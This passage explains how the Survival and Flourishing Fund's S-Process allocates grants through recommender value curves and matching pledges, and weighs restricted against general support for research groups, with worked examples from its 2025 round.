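4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which set how much money each can direct.
6. The software allocates $1,000 at a time. It picks the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, then gives the money to the applicant whom that recommender values most. It updates the values and repeats the step until the money runs out.
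7. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

This process can fund a project that only one recommender likes. Suppose six recommenders direct $100,000 each. All six think the first dollar to a benchmark group is worth 6 units, with the value of each further dollar falling linearly to zero at $1 million. One of them thinks the first dollar to a theory group is worth 12, falling linearly to zero at $200,000, and the other five think the theory group is worth nothing. She gives the theory group her entire $100,000, because each of those dollars is worth at least 6 to her there and no more than 6 at the benchmark group. The other five give their combined $500,000 to the benchmark group.

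If the software averaged the six opinions, the first dollar to the theory group would be worth only 2. Another dollar to the benchmark group would still be worth 2.4 after that group had received the whole $600,000, so the theory group would get nothing. The S-Process is therefore more likely than a committee that needs agreement to fund unusual research agendas, as well as bad ideas with one enthusiastic supporter.

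The 2025 round used both methods. Besides the human recommenders, it had a simulated one that used the average of everyone's curves and directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. FAR.AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 through the simulated recommender. MIRI received nothing through it, and got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track.

The figures show who paid for each grant, but not always who liked the applicant, because a recommender may give nothing to a favourite that others have already funded. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead MIRI, and the rules of an earlier round would have barred them from funding it.

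The S-Process can still influence what applicants plan. In the earlier round, a recommender's curve was by default a straight line:

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x / L)

Here v₀ is the value of the first dollar and L is the amount beyond which more money is useless. A group that needs $200,000 and says it can use no more has an L of $200,000, so its last few thousand dollars look almost worthless and it will probably get less than it needs. If it describes plans for $400,000, the 200,000th dollar looks half as valuable as the first. Recommenders could adjust the curve to allow for this, but one of them thought they had not adjusted it enough. Applicants therefore had a reason to add lower-priority projects, and a group that got the extra money might feel obliged to carry them out.

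The same recommender found that having a familiar kind of plan helped applicants. Most of the $9.6 million in that round went to groups openly connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, although the fund has no formal link to the movement.

### Matching pledges

The fund also offers to match other people's donations, partly to make grantees less dependent on the fund. In 2025 these offers made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of its recommendations.

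Under the terms in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an applicant chooses the matching rate, how much it wants as an ordinary grant and how much it hopes to raise elsewhere. For example, a group might ask for the first $35,000 as an ordinary grant, then $2 for every $1 it raises, up to $50,000 of donations. If the S-Process recommends $100,000, the group gets $35,000 outright and must raise $32,500 to claim the other $65,000.

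Applicants who accept a match get more weight in the S-Process. The software multiplies the recommenders' valuations by

expected value of the grant and the outside money it requires / value of the grant alone

If every dollar were equally useful and a group were sure to claim its full match, a pledge of $1 for every $1 raised would double the group's valuations. A pledge of $4 for every $1 would multiply them by only 1.25, because the group would have to raise only $0.25 for each dollar pledged. In practice, the advantage is smaller because extra dollars are worth less and some groups don't raise enough to claim the full match.

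When a funder matches donations, outside donors partly decide how much a group receives. This may help a group whose agenda they like, but it is risky for a group with few supporters. In December 2025, Palisade Research, which studies whether people could lose control of AI, had about seven months of funding left and was relying on a match of up to $1,133,000 to help it operate through 2026 (Palisade Research, 2025). Groups in this position may have to spend time on fundraising that they would rather spend on research.

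Matches may also bring in less new money than they appear to, because the fund counts donations promised before the match and donations from people who have never heard of it. A group that wants new supporters can exclude a regular large donor from its match, so that only other people's gifts count.

### When a restriction makes sense

Funders sometimes have good reasons to restrict a grant. They may have to account for the money to their own donors or to taxpayers, which is easier if they can point to a finished project. A new group has no record, so a small grant for one study lets the funder see its work before offering more. The funder may also know enough to judge one team but not the whole organisation, or may know of a need that the researchers have missed.

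In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to Rethink Priorities of $166,000 for its philosophy team and $28,000 for its AI strategy team, and described both as general support of those teams. Each team can choose its own questions, but Rethink Priorities can't move the money to its animal research. This compromise suits a funder who trusts a team's judgement but has no opinion on the rest of the organisation.

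Restrictions matter most when a funder disagrees with part of what an organisation does. A donor might value a nonprofit's research on AI models but think its political campaign is harmful. If the nonprofit accepts only general support, this donor may reasonably give nothing, and both the research and the campaign will lose funding.

However, a restriction may protect the donor less than it seems to. Suppose the nonprofit was going to spend $100,000 of its general support on the research, and the donor gives $150,000 for the same research. The nonprofit can move its own $100,000 to the campaign, so spending on the research rises by only $50,000. If D is the restricted gift and U is the unrestricted money that the nonprofit had planned to spend on the same work, the increase can be as small as

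max(0, D − U)

Rethink Priorities has offered to deal with this by raising an area's budget by the full amount of a donor's gift. One of its supporters became more optimistic about funding invertebrate research when he learned that the organisation spent no unrestricted money on it, and so had none to move elsewhere if he gave. Donors who think like him give nonprofits a reason not to spend unrestricted money on work that others might fund, even if the researchers think it is the most important work they could do.

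### What general support cannot fix

General support does not stop funders from favoring some research agendas when they choose which groups to fund. If a funder gives general support to ten interpretability groups and no theory groups, longer terms and earlier notice will not help a theory group that never receives a first grant.

The funder also decides whether to renew a grant. Every grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published 2025 list was for the general support of an organisation, team or researcher, but the fund warns past recipients that they may not get another. It changes its recommenders each round, which makes it harder for applicants to tailor their plans to particular people but also makes their income less predictable.

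A funder can reduce the pressure by writing down what it will look for at renewal, such as careful work and honest reports of failure, and by promising not to penalise a change of topic. Grantees will have to judge from its past decisions whether it keeps that promise. A funder can also limit its influence over which groups survive by letting people who disagree with it choose some of the grantees, as the S-Process sometimes does, though Tallinn still picks the recommenders and decides how much money each can direct.
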